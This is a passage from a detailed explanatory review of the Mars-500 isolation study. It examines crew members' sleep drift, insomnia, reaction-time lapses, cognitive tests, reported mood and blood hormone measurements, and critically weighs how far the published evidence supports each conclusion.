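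In many older isolation experiments, people who lived without clocks or daylight but controlled their own lamps settled into days of about 25 hours, very close to b's. According to *Expedition Cognition*, a review that covers isolation experiments in caves, the experimental procedures probably produced this long cycle, which researchers once thought was the natural human period. Mice showed a similar effect in *Lengthened circadian rhythms in mice with self-controlled ambient light intensity*, with activity cycles of about 24.5 hours when they could set the brightness of their cages. Mice are active at night, so the comparison with people is loose.

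Well-timed light can also keep a healthy person's circadian clock on a day that isn't 24 hours long. *Plasticity of the Intrinsic Period of the Human Circadian Timing System* reports an experiment that entrained people to days of 24.65 hours, about the length of a day on Mars, and to days of 23.5 hours. Light and habits would have had to delay b's clock by about 47 minutes in every cycle if his natural period was 24.2 hours, or by 29 minutes if it was 24.5 hours.

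The other men lived under the same lamps, but this happened only to b. After the simulation, b told interviewers that he often went to bed very late, especially on holidays, and sometimes slept in the daytime to make up for it. He did not consider this a disorder, and the medical screening had not identified one. Basner and colleagues conclude that he was probably a natural evening type, and that the lighting was too weak to keep him on a 24-hour day. Their recordings from before the simulation only modestly support this. In them, b fell asleep 70 minutes later on the second night than on the first and napped on both days, but c fell asleep even later on average and then kept to a 24-hour day for 17 months.

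Crew member b may also have been unusually sensitive to light. Cain, McGlashan and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Evening home lighting adversely impacts the circadian system and sleep* that the evening light of an average home suppresses melatonin by 0 to 87%, depending on the person. *Sex and age modulate the relationship between melanopsin-dependent light sensitivity and chronotype* links greater sensitivity to later sleep in young adult men. No one tested b's sensitivity, genes or hormones before the simulation, so this remains a guess.

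The evidence favours a combination of causes: a man inclined to stay up late, lamps he could leave on, and days too dim to reset his body clock. SIRIUS-19, a later four-month isolation experiment in the same Moscow complex, removed much of that freedom. Glos, Salanitro and colleagues (2026) report in *Sleep structure and autonomic nervous system state during four months of isolation* that organisers strictly regulated the schedule and provided at least 400 lux from 7:00 to 23:00. But the researchers recorded sleep on only eight nights, two of them outside the isolation period, too few to show whether anyone's sleep drifted.

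### Heart rhythms and the blue-light trial

The wrist data show that crew member b's sleep followed a 25-hour cycle, but not that his internal clock did. *Chronic Artificial Blue-Enriched White Light Is an Effective Countermeasure* (Najjar, Wolf and colleagues, 2014) reports that two of ten people wintering at the Concordia station in Antarctica had short periods when their activity drifted around the clock while their melatonin kept to 24 hours. Crew member b's drift lasted for more than a year at a fairly steady pace, which would be hard to sustain if his internal clock had stayed on 24 hours, but only a bodily measure such as melatonin could show whether it did.

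Vigo, Tuerlinckx and colleagues took 24-hour electrocardiograms of all six men before, during and after the confinement (*Circadian rhythm of autonomic cardiovascular control during Mars500 simulated mission to Mars*, 2013). They analysed heart rate variability, the small changes in the interval between beats, which reflect how the nervous system controls the heart. The daily rhythm in this variability weakened during the confinement. The average interval between beats in waking hours lengthened from 778 to 916 milliseconds, so the heart slowed from about 77 to 66 beats a minute. Vigo and colleagues suggest that less daylight and changes in mood could explain the weaker daily rhythm.

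Other explanations are at least as likely. The men moved less as the months passed, which would make their days more like their nights. The analysis also fitted a 24-hour curve and compared scheduled waking time with scheduled sleeping time. On many dates b was asleep when he was scheduled to be awake and awake when he was scheduled to sleep, so he alone could have flattened the average of six men. We therefore can't tell from the group result whether his clock ran on 25 hours. A later analysis, *Infradian cardiovascular rhythms and between subject cardiovascular coupling in Mars500 prolonged confinement* (2025), found a shared 173-day rhythm in the men's evening heart rates, which could repeat only three times in 520 days.

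The blue-light trial of days 439 to 499 could have been more informative. ESA planned for a team led by Luzian Wolf to expose the men to blue-enrich light in several two-week periods and measure their alertness, sleep and salivary melatonin. The team expected the light to strengthen the men's daily rhythms. In practice, blue light was scheduled from about 8:00 to 19:00 every day, together with red-tinted glasses, which filter out blue light. ESA's *Mars500 video diary 14* (2011) confirms that the men were wearing the glasses and lighting their modules in blue by the beginning of September, around day 456.

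Wolf's team does not appear to have published its results from Mars-500. The American team's comparison found no significant change in the crew's sleep or waking, but an average over six men could hide a change in one. Crew member b's own record still showed a near-25-hour cycle in the last 30 days, so the trial did not return him to a 24-hour day permanently. The light may have been too weak for him, or he may not have followed the schedule.

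Wolf also took part in the Concordia study, where the same approach had a measurable effect. The station alternated between standard white and blue-enriched lamps of about equal brightness, usually every two weeks. The evening rise in melatonin came about 31 minutes later than at the start under the standard lamps, but only 2 minutes later under the blue-enriched lamps. People also slept longer under the blue-enriched lamps, averaging 7 hours 27 minutes compared with 6 hours 45 minutes. A power failure in the freezer room left usable melatonin samples from only six of the ten participants. Correcting a half-hour delay is also a much smaller task than restoring a 24-hour schedule in a man whose sleep times had been moving around the clock for a year. If the Mars-500 saliva samples were taken as planned, they could still show whether b's internal clock was shifting along with his sleep.

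## Insomnia, alertness and tests of thinking

Crew member f kept to the common schedule, unlike a and b, but he slept less than anyone else and was the only one whose alertness clearly suffered. The evidence comes from a weekly reaction-time test, the Pennsylvania study's only measure of mental performance. Other teams gave the crew more demanding tests but published much less detail about the results.

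### A three-minute test of attention

The PVT-B is a three-minute version of the Psychomotor Vigilance Test, which normally takes ten minutes. The person taking it watches a red box on a laptop screen. After a random interval of 2 to 5 seconds, a yellow counter appears and he presses the space bar as quickly as he can. The counter then stops and shows his reaction time in milliseconds for one second. At that pace, he responds to roughly 40 to 50 signals per test.

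Basner and colleagues counted a reaction time of 355 milliseconds or more as a lapse of attention, so a lapse could be a response that was only slightly slow. They counted a press before the signal, or less than 130 milliseconds after it, as a false start. They also calculated response speed, which is one divided by the reaction time, so a man who reacts in 250 milliseconds has a speed of 4 per second.

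Practice hardly improves the scores, because the task requires no strategy and the random intervals make the signals hard to anticipate. The study tested each man 148 times, and on a test that people can learn, that much practice could have hidden a real decline in alertness.

The crew completed all 888 planned tests, one in the morning and one in the evening of each man's weekly test day. Raters checked videos of the men's faces for slow eyelid closures, a sign of sleepiness. After every test, each man recorded whether he had found it difficult. Earlier work had compared the three-minute version with the ten-minute one and found that the shorter version predicted performance on a simulated luggage-screening task, so the scores are somewhat relevant to practical work that requires steady attention.

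### The crew's results

As a group, the men responded faster and lapsed less often in the second half of the simulation (P < 0.0001 for both). They were also sleeping more by then, and Basner and colleagues conclude that this probably helped. There was no sign that 17 months of monotony reduced the crew's average attention.

The link with sleep is weaker when each man is considered separately. The table combines two sets of figures from the paper's supplement. Each cell gives uncorrected hours of sleep per day, followed by the average number of errors (lapses and false starts) per test.

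| Crew member | Days 1–130 | Days 131–260 | Days 261–390 | Days 391–520 | Whole simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7.57 / 0.47 | 7.56 / 0.36 | 8.04 / 0.39 | 8.61 / 0.64 | 7.94 / 0.47 |
| b | 6.97 / 0.37 | 7.51 / 0.32 | 7.80 / 0.33 | 7.91 / 0.44 | 7.55 / 0.36 |
| c | 7.21 / 0.84 | 7.02 / 0.58 | 7.32 / 0.45 | 7.45 / 0.72 | 7.25 / 0.65 |
| d | 7.53 / 0.84 | 7.71 / 0.72 | 8.00 / 0.87 | 7.91 / 0.78 | 7.79 / 0.80 |
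| e | 6.61 / 1.17 | 7.04 / 2.18 | 7.52 / 1.14 | 7.89 / 0.84 | 7.26 / 1.34 |
| f | 6.80 / 4.78 | 6.55 / 6.11 | 6.33 / 6.39 | 6.48 / 5.03 | 6.54 / 5.59 |

Crew member a slept an hour a day more in the last quarter than in the first, but made slightly more errors. Crew member e's sleep increased even more, and he made fewer errors in the last quarter than in the first. In the second quarter, however, he made nearly twice as many errors as in the first, despite sleeping longer. The crew averaged 1.41 errors per test in both the first and last quarters. Lapses had become rarer, but false starts had become more common by the third quarter, largely because of crew member f.

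The two men whose sleep did not follow the common schedule made the fewest errors. Crew member b made 54 in 148 tests. Irregular sleep apparently did little harm to his attention as long as he slept enough. But he took the morning test after waking up, so he may have avoided being tested in the middle of his biological night. Weekly testing would also have missed most of the days when he got up for breakfast after too little sleep.

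### Crew member f's short nights

Over the whole simulation, crewmember f slept about 530 hours less than the average of the other five men, or roughly an hour less per day. He was also the only one whose sleep became shorter, falling from 6.80 hours a day in the first quarter to 6.33 in the third before recovering slightly.

Basner and colleagues attribute the decline to persistent and worsening sleep-onset insomnia (trouble falling asleep). They publish crew member f's total sleep but not how long he took to fall asleep, so readers can't track the insomnia from month to month. His own ratings suggest that his sleep was poor throughout but did not steadily worsen. On a scale from 0 for good sleep to 100 for poor sleep, he averaged 48 in the first quarter, 51 in the third and 42 in the last. Crew member e's average for the whole simulation was 41, nearly as bad as f's 47, although e slept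 43 minutes a day longer.

Crew member f made 64% of the crew's lapses and 48% of its false starts, whereas an equal share would have been about 17%. These percentages and the error totals imply that he averaged about 4.7 lapses and 0.9 false starts per test, compared with averages of about 0.5 and 0.2 among the other five. He therefore responded slowly to roughly one signal in ten.

The videos suggest that he was sleepy as well as slow. Raters saw signs of sleepiness in 51 of the 888 tests, of which 39 were f's, ten were e's, and two were from the other four men. f reported finding the test difficult after 38 of his 148 tests (26%), compared with an average of 1.6% for the others. Basner and colleagues don't say whether these were the same tests in which he looked sleepy. If they were, he usually noticed when he was struggling, and a commander could have used f's reports as a warning.

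Basner and colleagues warn that such lapses could be dangerous during a docking, a spacewalk or an emergency, but they don't report any simulated task that went wrong because of the lapses. Crew member f also gave the highest ratings of stress and tiredness in the crew and reported many of the crew's conflicts, so his poor sleep may have been part of a wider strain.

### Accumulated sleep loss as an explanation

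Laboratory experiments have shown that when people sleep too little every night, their attention gets worse from day to day, even if each night is no shorter than the last. Basner and colleagues cite this research as evidence that regularly sleeping less than seven hours leads to cumulative deficits, and that regularly sleeping six hours or less leads to escalating errors on vigilance tests.

Crew member f slept little enough that such deficits would be expected. The actigraph usually overestimates sleep by 26 minutes, and after correcting for this, he averaged about 6.1 hours overall and 5.9 hours in the third quarter. The true figures may be lower, because the overestimate grows with the time a man lies awake. He also made more errors as his sleep shortened over the first three quarters, and fewer when it recovered a little in the fourth.

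But his errors did not keep rising. He made only 5% more per test in the last quarter than in the first. If he needed seven hours of sleep a night and got 6.1, a simple running total would have left him about 470 hours short by day 520. The deficit must have levelled off, or he recovered part of it on longer nights that don't show in the quarterly averages. Laboratory results from days or weeks of short sleep can't simply be extended to 17 months.

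Comparing f with e makes it harder to attribute f's errors to sleep loss alone. In the first quarter, e slept 11 minutes a day less than f but made 1.17 errors per test, compared with f's 4.78. The gap was already large before f's sleep had shortened much. Undetected time awake could explain some of it if f lay awake for much longer than e, but the same imperfect device measured both men's sleep.

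Basner and colleagues cite evidence that people differ consistently in how badly sleep loss affects them, and that these differences are partly inherited. Perhaps f was unusually vulnerable. He may also have been naturally slow to respond. A man who normally took 330 milliseconds to react would often cross the 355-millisecond threshold even when fully rested, while one who normally took 230 would rarely cross it. Results from before the simulation could have settled this, but the paper reports none.

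Sleep loss therefore probably caused some of f's errors, and the videos are more direct evidence of this than the sleep totals. It is less likely to explain why he made more than four times as many errors as e, who made the second most. Basner and colleagues are more confident. In 2013 they called his performance "consistent with" chronic partial sleep deprivation, and in 2014 they stated that his insomnia resulted in such deprivation and in frequent deficits in alertness.

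### Brain-wave recordings of sleep

A Russian team recorded the crew's sleep with polysomnography, which can detect the quiet wakefulness that an actigraph misses. *Влияние длительной изоляции и ожидания значимого события на сон человека* (roughly, "The effect of long isolation and the expectation of a significant event on human sleep"), by Zavalko, Rasskazova and colleagues (2013), reports recordings made before the simulation, at four points during it, and afterwards. Each recording covered two consecutive nights, according to a review by Zivi, De Gennaro and Ferlazzo (2020), *Sleep in Isolated, Confined, and Extreme (ICE)*. The first was made ten weeks before the hatch closed and the last two weeks after it opened. That schedule allows for 72 nights for the six men, of which 63 produced usable data.

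During the isolation, the men took longer to fall asleep, and their sleep efficiency, the share of time in bed spent asleep, declined. Their sleep differed most clearly from the recordings made before the simulation about six weeks before the isolation ended. Nights with low efficiency also became more common shortly before the simulated Mars landing and less common again two weeks after it. Zavalko, Rasskazova and colleagues conclude that anticipating an important event can make it harder for healthy men to fall asleep.

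The increase in poor nights before the landing agrees with the wrist data, which showed shorter sleep in the same period. The result from late in the simulation can also be consistent with the wrist data, even though they showed the men sleeping longer than ever by then. A man who goes to bed earlier or gets up later can sleep more in total and also spend more time awake in bed. But the brain-wave recordings strengthen the suspicion that some of the additional "sleep" in the wrist data was quiet wakefulness.

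Anticipation may not be the whole explanation, since Zivi and colleagues report that the men still took longer than before to fall asleep after the confinement ended. The recordings also cover at most eight nights per man during the 520 days, and f's insomnia could have lowered the average of such a small group even if the others slept much as before.

The effect on deep sleep is less certain. In the text of their review, Zivi and colleagues write that the men took longer to reach slow-wave sleep, the deepest stage. But according to their table and the original paper's abstract, the men reached it sooner, so the text is probably wrong. Zivi and colleagues also note that the men had less slow-wave sleep after leaving the chamber than in the last part of the isolation.

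In a follow-up paper, *Night sleep structural alteration as a function of individual strategy*, Zavalko, Boritko and colleagues (2016) looked for a link between sleep and ways of coping with stress. They divided the men into a "control" group and a "search" group using motivation tests, a colour-preference test and a coordination test that reflected how the men worked as equipment operators. The control group had trouble falling asleep before both the Mars landing and the end of the simulation, while the search group had trouble only before the end. The control group's internal sleep structure was more stable. With only six men, one unusual sleeper could have produced such a contrast, so the result is better treated as an idea for a larger study than as a finding about coping styles.

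### Task switching, memory and arithmetic

The best evidence that confinement impaired more complex thinking comes from LODGEAD, a project on loneliness and the ability to control one's attention. *Emotional and cognitive adaptation during 520 days of isolation* (van Baarsen, Ferlazzo and colleagues, 2012) presents results from the 105-day confinement and the first seven months of the 520-day one. The men completed questionnaires and computer tasks that required them to switch repeatedly from one rule to another.

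Such tasks usually produce a switch cost, meaning that people respond more slowly just after the rule changes than when it stays the same. They also produce backward inhibition. To start a new task, people suppress the one they have just left, so returning to it soon afterwards takes extra time. For example, people are slower on the last task in the sequence A, B, A than in the sequence C, B, A. A smaller delay is not necessarily an improvement, because it can mean that the old task was never properly suppressed and kept competing for attention.

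In both confinements, the men's switch cost increased and their backward inhibition decreased. Van Baarsen and colleagues interpret this to mean that inhibition weakened, leaving all the tasks active at once and interfering with one another. The increase in switch cost is notable because people generally get faster at such tasks with practice. But the published summary gives no effect sizes or individual scores, and the team urges caution because so few men took part.

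Loneliness also increased overall, though the men differed considerably. Those who felt less supported by their colleagues tended to feel lonelier, and this association at first grew stronger. Loneliness was unrelated to control of attention before the isolation. Van Baarsen and colleagues suggest that confinement produced a general distress that affected both loneliness and control of attention. They think preventing loneliness might therefore also protect thinking, but they did not test any way of preventing it.

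These results don't contradict the improvement on the PVT-B. Pressing a button at a signal requires alertness but no switching between rules, so a man can stay quick at it while getting worse at switching between tasks. The results also come from the first seven months, before the simulated arrival at Mars, and the crew's reaction times improved mainly after that.

Another team gave the men WinSCAT, a set of computer tests developed for spaceflight. According to De la Torre, Mestre and Guil (2012), in *Neurocognitive performance during Mars500 simulation*, the tests measured abilities including attention, working memory, visual-spatial processing, reaction time and arithmetic. They report that scores varied between the men and from month to month, but don't say in their summary whether performance rose or fell overall.

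In *Neurocognitive performance using the Windows spaceflight cognitive assessment tool (WinSCAT)*, the same researchers (De la Torre, Mestre Navas and Guil Bozal, 2014) later analysed the first eight months by age and language, and reported that the tests could detect differences in reaction time and accuracy. Each language group had only three men, so these comparisons can't separate the effect of language or age from ordinary differences between individuals.

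The crew also practised docking a spacecraft by hand, using a training program that ESA says was designed for a situation in which both professional pilots are ill and an untrained crewmate has to take over. The trainee steers a virtual object through a series of rings, at levels that range from very easy to too hard. ESA explains that the task is difficult because a spacecraft can move in three directions and turn about three axes, and turning it does not change its path. People have to unlearn the expectation that a vehicle goes where it points, as a car or an aeroplane usually does. Regular scores on this task could have shown whether f's lapses affected his flying, but ESA's description covers only the plan.

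### Exercise and brain activity

Other research examined whether exercise protects thinking during confinement. *Exercise as a countermeasure to psycho-physiological deconditioning during long-term confinement* (2010), about the 105-day run, assumes that mood and thinking deteriorate in confinement because people are physically inactive. Stefan Schneider and colleagues returned to the question in the 520-day run, with a 2013 study of exercise, frontal brain activity and cognitive performance.

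A drop in the brain's electrical activity does not necessarily mean worse thinking, although news reports have made the crew's brain activity sound alarming. Popular Science's *This Is What Traveling To Mars Does To Your Brain*, for example, summarised a study in *Physiology and Behavior* as showing that the isolation caused high stress and low brain activity. In *Exercise in Isolation*, an Antarctic study that Schneider co-wrote, brain activity fell in people who exercised regularly, while their mood stayed steady. Those who didn't exercise showed no significant change in brain activity, but their mood deteriorated. Scores on three cognitive games did not differ significantly between the groups or over time.

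Abeln, Klein and colleagues (2021), in *Neuropsychological effects of isolation and physical exercise regimen during SIRIUS-19*, found a similar pattern during the later four-month isolation in Moscow. The six volunteers' brain activity fell, but their cognitive performance remained stable. The groups in these studies were small, so the tests could have missed a modest decline in performance.

*Human Neurophysiological State in Long-term Isolation* (Kovaleva, Skedina and Potapov, 2017) found no distinct signs of stress in the Mars-500 crew's brain recordings. The Russian team recorded the brain's rhythms and its slow, steady voltage, which they use as an indicator of energy metabolism. They defined a stress reaction as a marked drop in that voltage combined with an imbalance between the two sides of the brain in the alpha rhythm, which is typical of relaxed wakefulness. None of the six men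 showed this combination, although their brain activity did react to important events. That must include f, who had insomnia and high stress ratings, so the measure may not be sensitive to the kind of strain he was under.

*A review of alterations to the brain during spaceflight* reports that brain scans after the simulation showed changes near the right temporoparietal junction in the men's white matter, the fibres that connect brain regions. The review suggests that such changes might make it harder for a crew to adapt to the new and complex environment of Mars. This remains speculation until someone links the scans to performance on a relevant task.

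### Abilities that the crew's tests did not cover

Basner and colleagues say that they measured only vigilance and may have missed changes in other kinds of thinking. LODGEAD and WinSCAT cover some of these with tests of task switching, memory and arithmetic. But no published Mars-500 result appears to measure complex reasoning, the quality of individual judgement or creativity. ESA describes a protocol on group functioning and decision making, and IAF's *Behaviour, Performance and Psychosocial Issues in Space*, a 2012 conference programme, includes a paper on groupthink in the crew. Both concern how the men worked together, not how well each could reason through a hard problem.

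Tests of reaction speed are seriously limited as a measure of long deliberation. A person can react quickly to a signal and still cling to a bad argument, miss an alternative or stop having new ideas, and someone who reacts slowly may still reason well. Crew member f's slow reactions are a reason to worry about him as a pilot, but we can't tell from them how well he reasoned when he had time to think.

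Suitable tests exist. *Effects of acute exposures to carbon dioxide on decision making and cognition* describes an experiment in which astronaut-like volunteers took a test of complex decision making and *Cognition*, a battery of ten cognitive tests. The designers of *Cognition* made it hard enough that highly capable people would not all score near the maximum.

In *Cognitive Performance During Confinement and Sleep Restriction*, Nasrini, Hermosillo and colleagues (2020) gave the same battery to 32 participants in NASA's Human Exploration Research Analog, a series of simulated space missions on the ground. The participants became faster as their missions went on, without becoming less accurate. Practice could explain much of that improvement, because many of these tasks are easier to learn than the PVT-B. The missions also lasted only one or two weeks, which is far too short to show how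 well anyone reasons after a year in confinement.

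## Mood, depressive symptoms and emotional judgement

The research teams measured mood mainly through the men's own reports. On average, the crew reported very little distress. But crew member e reported depressive symptoms in nearly every week, while three of his crewmates reported none in 74 weeks. In a test before the simulation, e was the least inclined of the six to present himself in a good light, so part of the difference may be that he answered more frankly.

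### The depression inventory and the mood scale

One evening a week, each man completed the Beck Depression Inventory for the preceding seven days. The standard version has 21 questions on symptoms such as sadness, guilt, loss of pleasure and changes in sleep or appetite, each scored from 0 to 3 points. Basner and colleagues removed the question on suicidal thoughts out of cultural sensitivity, which left 20 questions and a maximum of 60 points. The usual cut-offs are 14 points for mild depression and 20 for moderate. Removing a question can only lower a total, so the shortened form may have missed some weeks of mild depression.

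The Profile of Mood States, which the men completed one morning a week, asks about the present moment. They rated how well each of 37 adjectives described them. The ratings add up to scores for tension (T), depression (D), anger (A), fatigue (F), confusion (C) and vigour (V), and a summary score called total mood disturbance (TMD) combines the six:

$$\text{TMD} = T + D + A + F + C - V$$

Because the formula subtracts vigour, a man can get a fairly high total just by reporting little energy. Crew member a reported almost no unpleasant feelings, but his total was nearly twice that of crew member d, who felt much more vigorous.

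Basner and colleagues converted all scores to a range from 0 to 100. The table gives crew averages for the two questionnaires and three of the weekly rating scales. Higher numbers are worse.

| Crew average | Days 1–130 | Days 131–260 | Days 261–390 | Days 391–520 | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depressive symptoms | 1.5 | 1.4 | 3.1 | 2.8 | <0.0001 |
| Confusion | 4.6 | 4.6 | 6.9 | 7.7 | <0.0001 |
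| Total mood disturbance | 9.7 | 10.7 | 10.6 | 10.6 | 0.14 |
| Unhappiness | 18.2 | 20.6 | 20.3 | 20.0 | 0.10 |
| Feeling sick | 9.4 | 9.1 | 13.2 | 12.7 | <0.0001 |
| Stress | 12.4 | 14.6 | 15.1 | 14.9 | 0.03 |

In their text, Basner and colleagues compare depressive symptoms in the two halves of the simulation, but the figures they quote, 3.1 and 2.8, are the averages for the third and fourth quarters. The same table gives tension in the second quarter as 4.6, which is almost certainly a misprint, since the other quarters range from 1.6 to 2.0 and the average for the whole simulation is 1.8.

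Nearly all of the rise in depressive symptoms came from one man, crew member e. The published standard errors for the four quarters (1.4, 1.4, 2.8 and 2.5) are almost the same as the group averages, which is what happens when five people score zero and the sixth does not. Based on these figures, e's score rose from about 8 out of 100 in the first half to about 16 in the second, or from roughly 5 to 10 points on the 60-point inventory. Confusion was more widely shared, with crew member b averaging 13.2 on that scale and c averaging 6.8, compared with 13.8 for e.

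### Crew member e's symptoms

Crew member e reported some depressive symptoms in 93% of weeks, or about 69 of the 74, but in most of those weeks he scored below the threshold for mild depression. His weekly score averaged about 7 out of 60, half that threshold. It reached the range for mild depression in seven weeks and for moderate depression in one.

His most frequent symptoms were changes in sleep (9.5% of the total), feelings of being punished (8.7%), tiredness (8.2%), guilt (8.0%) and loss of pleasure (8.0%). Basner and colleagues classify 58.2% of his symptoms as somatic (bodily) and 41.8% as affective (emotional), but their somatic group includes sadness, crying and loss of pleasure. Excluding the suicide question, the affective group has seven of the inventory's 20 questions (35%), so he reported somewhat more affective symptoms than if his symptoms had been spread evenly across the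 questions. Guilt and a sense of punishment are also hard to attribute to poor sleep or cramped quarters.

The next table compares the men's averages over the whole simulation. Higher scores are worse, except for vigour. The social desirability score comes from the test before the simulation, and a high score suggests that a man tends to describe himself too favourably.

| Crew member | Social desirability | Depressive symptoms | Total mood disturbance | Vigour | Unhappiness | Mental fatigue | Stress |
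|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 81 | 0 | 9.7 | 41.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| b | 69 | 0 | 10.1 | 48.8 | 9.8 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| c | 56 | 0 | 5.3 | 77.0 | 20.9 | 31.8 | 21.5 |
| d | 56 | 0.4 | 5.0 | 72.2 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| e | 25 | 12.1 | 19.6 | 22.0 | 49.8 | 44.1 | 31.1 |
| f | 81 | 0.5 | 12.8 | 28.5 | 35.1 | 40.0 | 31.5 |

Crew member e had the crew's highest average on all five unpleasant moods and the lowest on vigour. He also reported about half of the crew's conflicts. But his averages for the unpleasant moods ranged only from 4.6 to 13.8 out of 100, and his unhappiness rating was at the middle of the scale. His alertness did not decline with his mood. He made fewer errors on the reaction-time test in the last quarter than in any other, although his depressive symptoms were still well above their level in the first half.

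### Worse mood or franker answers

In the two weeks before the hatch closed, each man marked 16 statements as true or false on the Social Desirability Scale-17. One statement, according to *Social desirability and self-reported health risk behaviors in web-based research*, is "I never hesitate helping someone in case of emergency". Few people can honestly agree with every statement of this kind. Crew member e gave the flattering answer to four of the 16, c and d to nine each, b to 11, and a and f to 13 each.

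A high social desirability score doesn't prove that someone is lying. *Absence of social desirability bias in the evaluation of chronic disease self-management* distinguishes the wish to impress others from self-deception, and according to Basner and colleagues, cultural values and lasting personality traits can also raise the score. But the men had reasons to hide distress. Several had worked with cosmonauts or astronauts, and *Space exploration and lifestyle medicine*, a review of astronaut health, notes that astronauts are reluctant to have their emotions monitored.

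Among the five men other than crew member e, there is no clear link between social desirability scores and reported mood. If frankness alone explained the differences in mood, the men with the highest social desirability scores should have reported the least distress. Crew member f shared the highest score with crew member a, yet he gave the crew's highest ratings for stress and the second highest for unhappiness. Crew member d had a much lower score and reported hardly any distress.

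The depression inventory looks unreliable for several of the men. Crew member f consistently reported poor sleep and tiredness on the weekly rating scales, and Basner and colleagues found that his short nights, slow reactions and sleepy face supported these reports. Yet he averaged only about one point every three weeks on the inventory, which also covers sleep, tiredness and concentration. Crew member c rated his tiredness at 41.8 out of 100, almost as high as f did, but ticked nothing on the inventory in 74 weeks. Crew members a and b ticked nothing either, although b's sleep times were shifting around the clock and a was sleeping an hour more per day by the last quarter.

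This could be innocent, because the inventory measures changes from what is normal for a person, and after a few months a daily nap or a bad night may have seemed normal, as b's late hours did to him. Still, a, b and c each answered zero to all 1,480 questions (20 a week for 74 weeks). Some of them may have stopped considering the questions, or decided early on not to admit to any symptoms.

The behavioural evidence on e is mixed. He looked sleepy in the test videos more often than anyone except f and made the second most errors, so his complaints of tiredness were probably genuine. But his errors peaked in the second quarter, before his depressive symptoms increased, and he slept longer as those symptoms got worse. Depression can make people sleep more, but four of the other five men also slept more as the months passed. Wrist recordings also can't confirm guilt or a loss of pleasure.

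Crew member e probably felt worse than most of the others, but the inventory exaggerates the difference. Crew member f almost certainly had more symptoms than he ticked. Crew member d's good reports are the most believable, because he was the most active man in the crew, slept well and made few errors. Crew member a's are the least informative, because he reported no stress at all and almost no unhappiness in 17 months.

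### Ratings of pleasant and unpleasant pictures

Testing a man without asking him how he feels might avoid this problem. Wang and colleagues had the crew rate photographs from the International Affective Picture System, a standard collection that includes snakes, accidents, household objects, landscapes and babies. In each of eight sessions, from day 64 to day 512, every man saw 50 pictures for six seconds each. He rated each picture on two scales from 1 to 9, one for valence (how unpleasant or pleasant it was) and one for arousal (how calm or excited it made him).

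Fifteen of the pictures (five pleasant, five unpleasant and five neutral) were the same in every session. The other 35 (seven pleasant, seven unpleasant and 21 neutral) were new each time. The men therefore saw 295 different pictures over the study.

As the months passed, the men appeared to rate the new unpleasant pictures less negatively, with the mildest ratings on day 421. The effect of the session on valence ratings depended on the kind of picture (P = 0.017). Ratings of pleasant and neutral pictures did not show the same shift, and arousal ratings did not change significantly for any kind.

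The evidence for the shift is weak. Wang and colleagues found no significant difference in the ratings of unpleasant pictures between any two sessions. They rely instead on the gap between pleasant and unpleasant pictures, which was significant in six sessions but not on day 366 (P = 0.06) or day 421 (P = 0.052). Two results that narrowly miss the significance threshold don't show that the gap was smaller on those days, because the ratings may have varied more from man to man.

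The pictures could also have caused the shift. It appeared only in ratings of the new pictures, and each session had just seven new unpleasant ones. If those shown on day 421 were milder, the ratings would have risen without any change in the men. Wang and colleagues publish the standard ratings for all the new pictures together but not for each session, so readers can't check this. The 15 repeated pictures allow a fairer comparison. Their ratings did not change significantly, but the men may have remembered their earlier answers, which would have kept the ratings steady.

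Five of the six men showed the shift, all except the one Wang and colleagues call E, and they conclude that individual differences did not cause it. But a milder set of pictures would also have affected most of the men together. E may not be the man with the depressive symptoms.

They explain the shift as psychological defence, arguing that as stress accumulated, the men became reluctant to face anything that might make them feel worse and protected themselves by judging unpleasant pictures more favourably. On this view, a milder rating is a bad sign. The correlations partly support this explanation, because higher mood disturbance went with milder ratings of new unpleasant pictures (a correlation of 0.47, where 1 would be a perfect match).

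But higher mood disturbance correlated even more strongly with lower ratings of new pleasant pictures (−0.67). Men in a bad mood apparently found unpleasant pictures less unpleasant and pleasant ones less pleasant. A defence against bad feelings would explain only the change in how they rated unpleasant pictures. The pattern looks more like the emotional flatness that *Human social isolation and stress*, a systematic review, calls "psychological hibernation". But arousal ratings stayed steady, which counts against that explanation too, since a man whose emotions had gone flat should have found the pictures less exciting.

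The correlations also seem to combine all 48 results from the six men as if they were independent. They may only mean that the men who were usually in a worse mood also tended to choose ratings near the middle of the scale. Boredom could have had the same effect. Each session took about 35 minutes, including the mood form, and Wang and colleagues report that long, monotonous questionnaires upset some of the men.

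### Serotonin, norepinephrine and cortisol

Wang and colleagues also measured four substances in blood samples taken from the men before breakfast. These included serotonin and norepinephrine, which help regulate the body's response to stress, and cortisol, the best-known stress hormone.

| Average level | 7 days before | Day 60 | Day 120 | Day 168 | Day 249 | Day 300 | Day 360 | Day 418 | Day 510 | 7 days after |
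|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serotonin (ng/ml) | 239 | 261 | 213 | 201 | 427 | 379 | 385 | 312 | 298 | 324 |
| Norepinephrine (pg/ml) | 413 | 459 | 528 | 506 | 782 | 873 | 745 | 650 | 624 | 623 |
| Cortisol (µg/dl) | 18.4 | 13.2 | 17.2 | 17.2 | 18.8 | 14.4 | 21.3 | 15.1 | 23.8 | 15.8 |

Serotonin more than doubled between days 168 and 249, and norepinephrine peaked on day 300 at 73% above its day 168 level. Cortisol fluctuated and was highest ten days before the end. All three changed significantly over the simulation. Dopamine fell around day 249 and stayed low, but this change was not quite statistically significant (P = 0.067). *Multi-System Adaptation to Confinement During the 180-Day Controlled Ecological Life Support System* reports that stress hormones did not change in the earlier 105-day confinement.

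The increases are large, but they are hard to connect with mood. The day 249 samples came from the week the crew was loading the lander, six days before the simulated landing. Wang and colleagues link the rise to coping with these new demands, which they think raised the crew's enthusiasm and energy. Higher norepinephrine correlated with more vigour (0.33) but also with more total mood disturbance (0.41), even though vigour lowers the disturbance score. Cortisol showed almost no correlation with mood disturbance (−0.08). Most of the serotonin in blood comes from the gut and does not readily enter the brain, so blood serotonin is a poor guide to mood.

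The laboratory also tested each sample only once, and each man gave only one sample before the simulation. A week after the hatch opened, serotonin and norepinephrine were still significantly above that baseline. This could mean that the strain had lasting effects, or that the baseline was unusually low.

### Whether mood slumped in the third quarter

Some researchers expect people on long missions to feel worst just after the midpoint. *Biobehavioral and psychosocial stress changes during three 8–12 month spaceflight analog missions* explains the theory behind this "third-quarter phenomenon", which is that the novelty has worn off by then but the end is still far away, and mood recovers once the end is near. At Antarctic stations the third quarter usually falls in the harshest part of winter, when people can't go outside. Mars-500 had no seasons, so it should have been a cleaner test of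 the theory.

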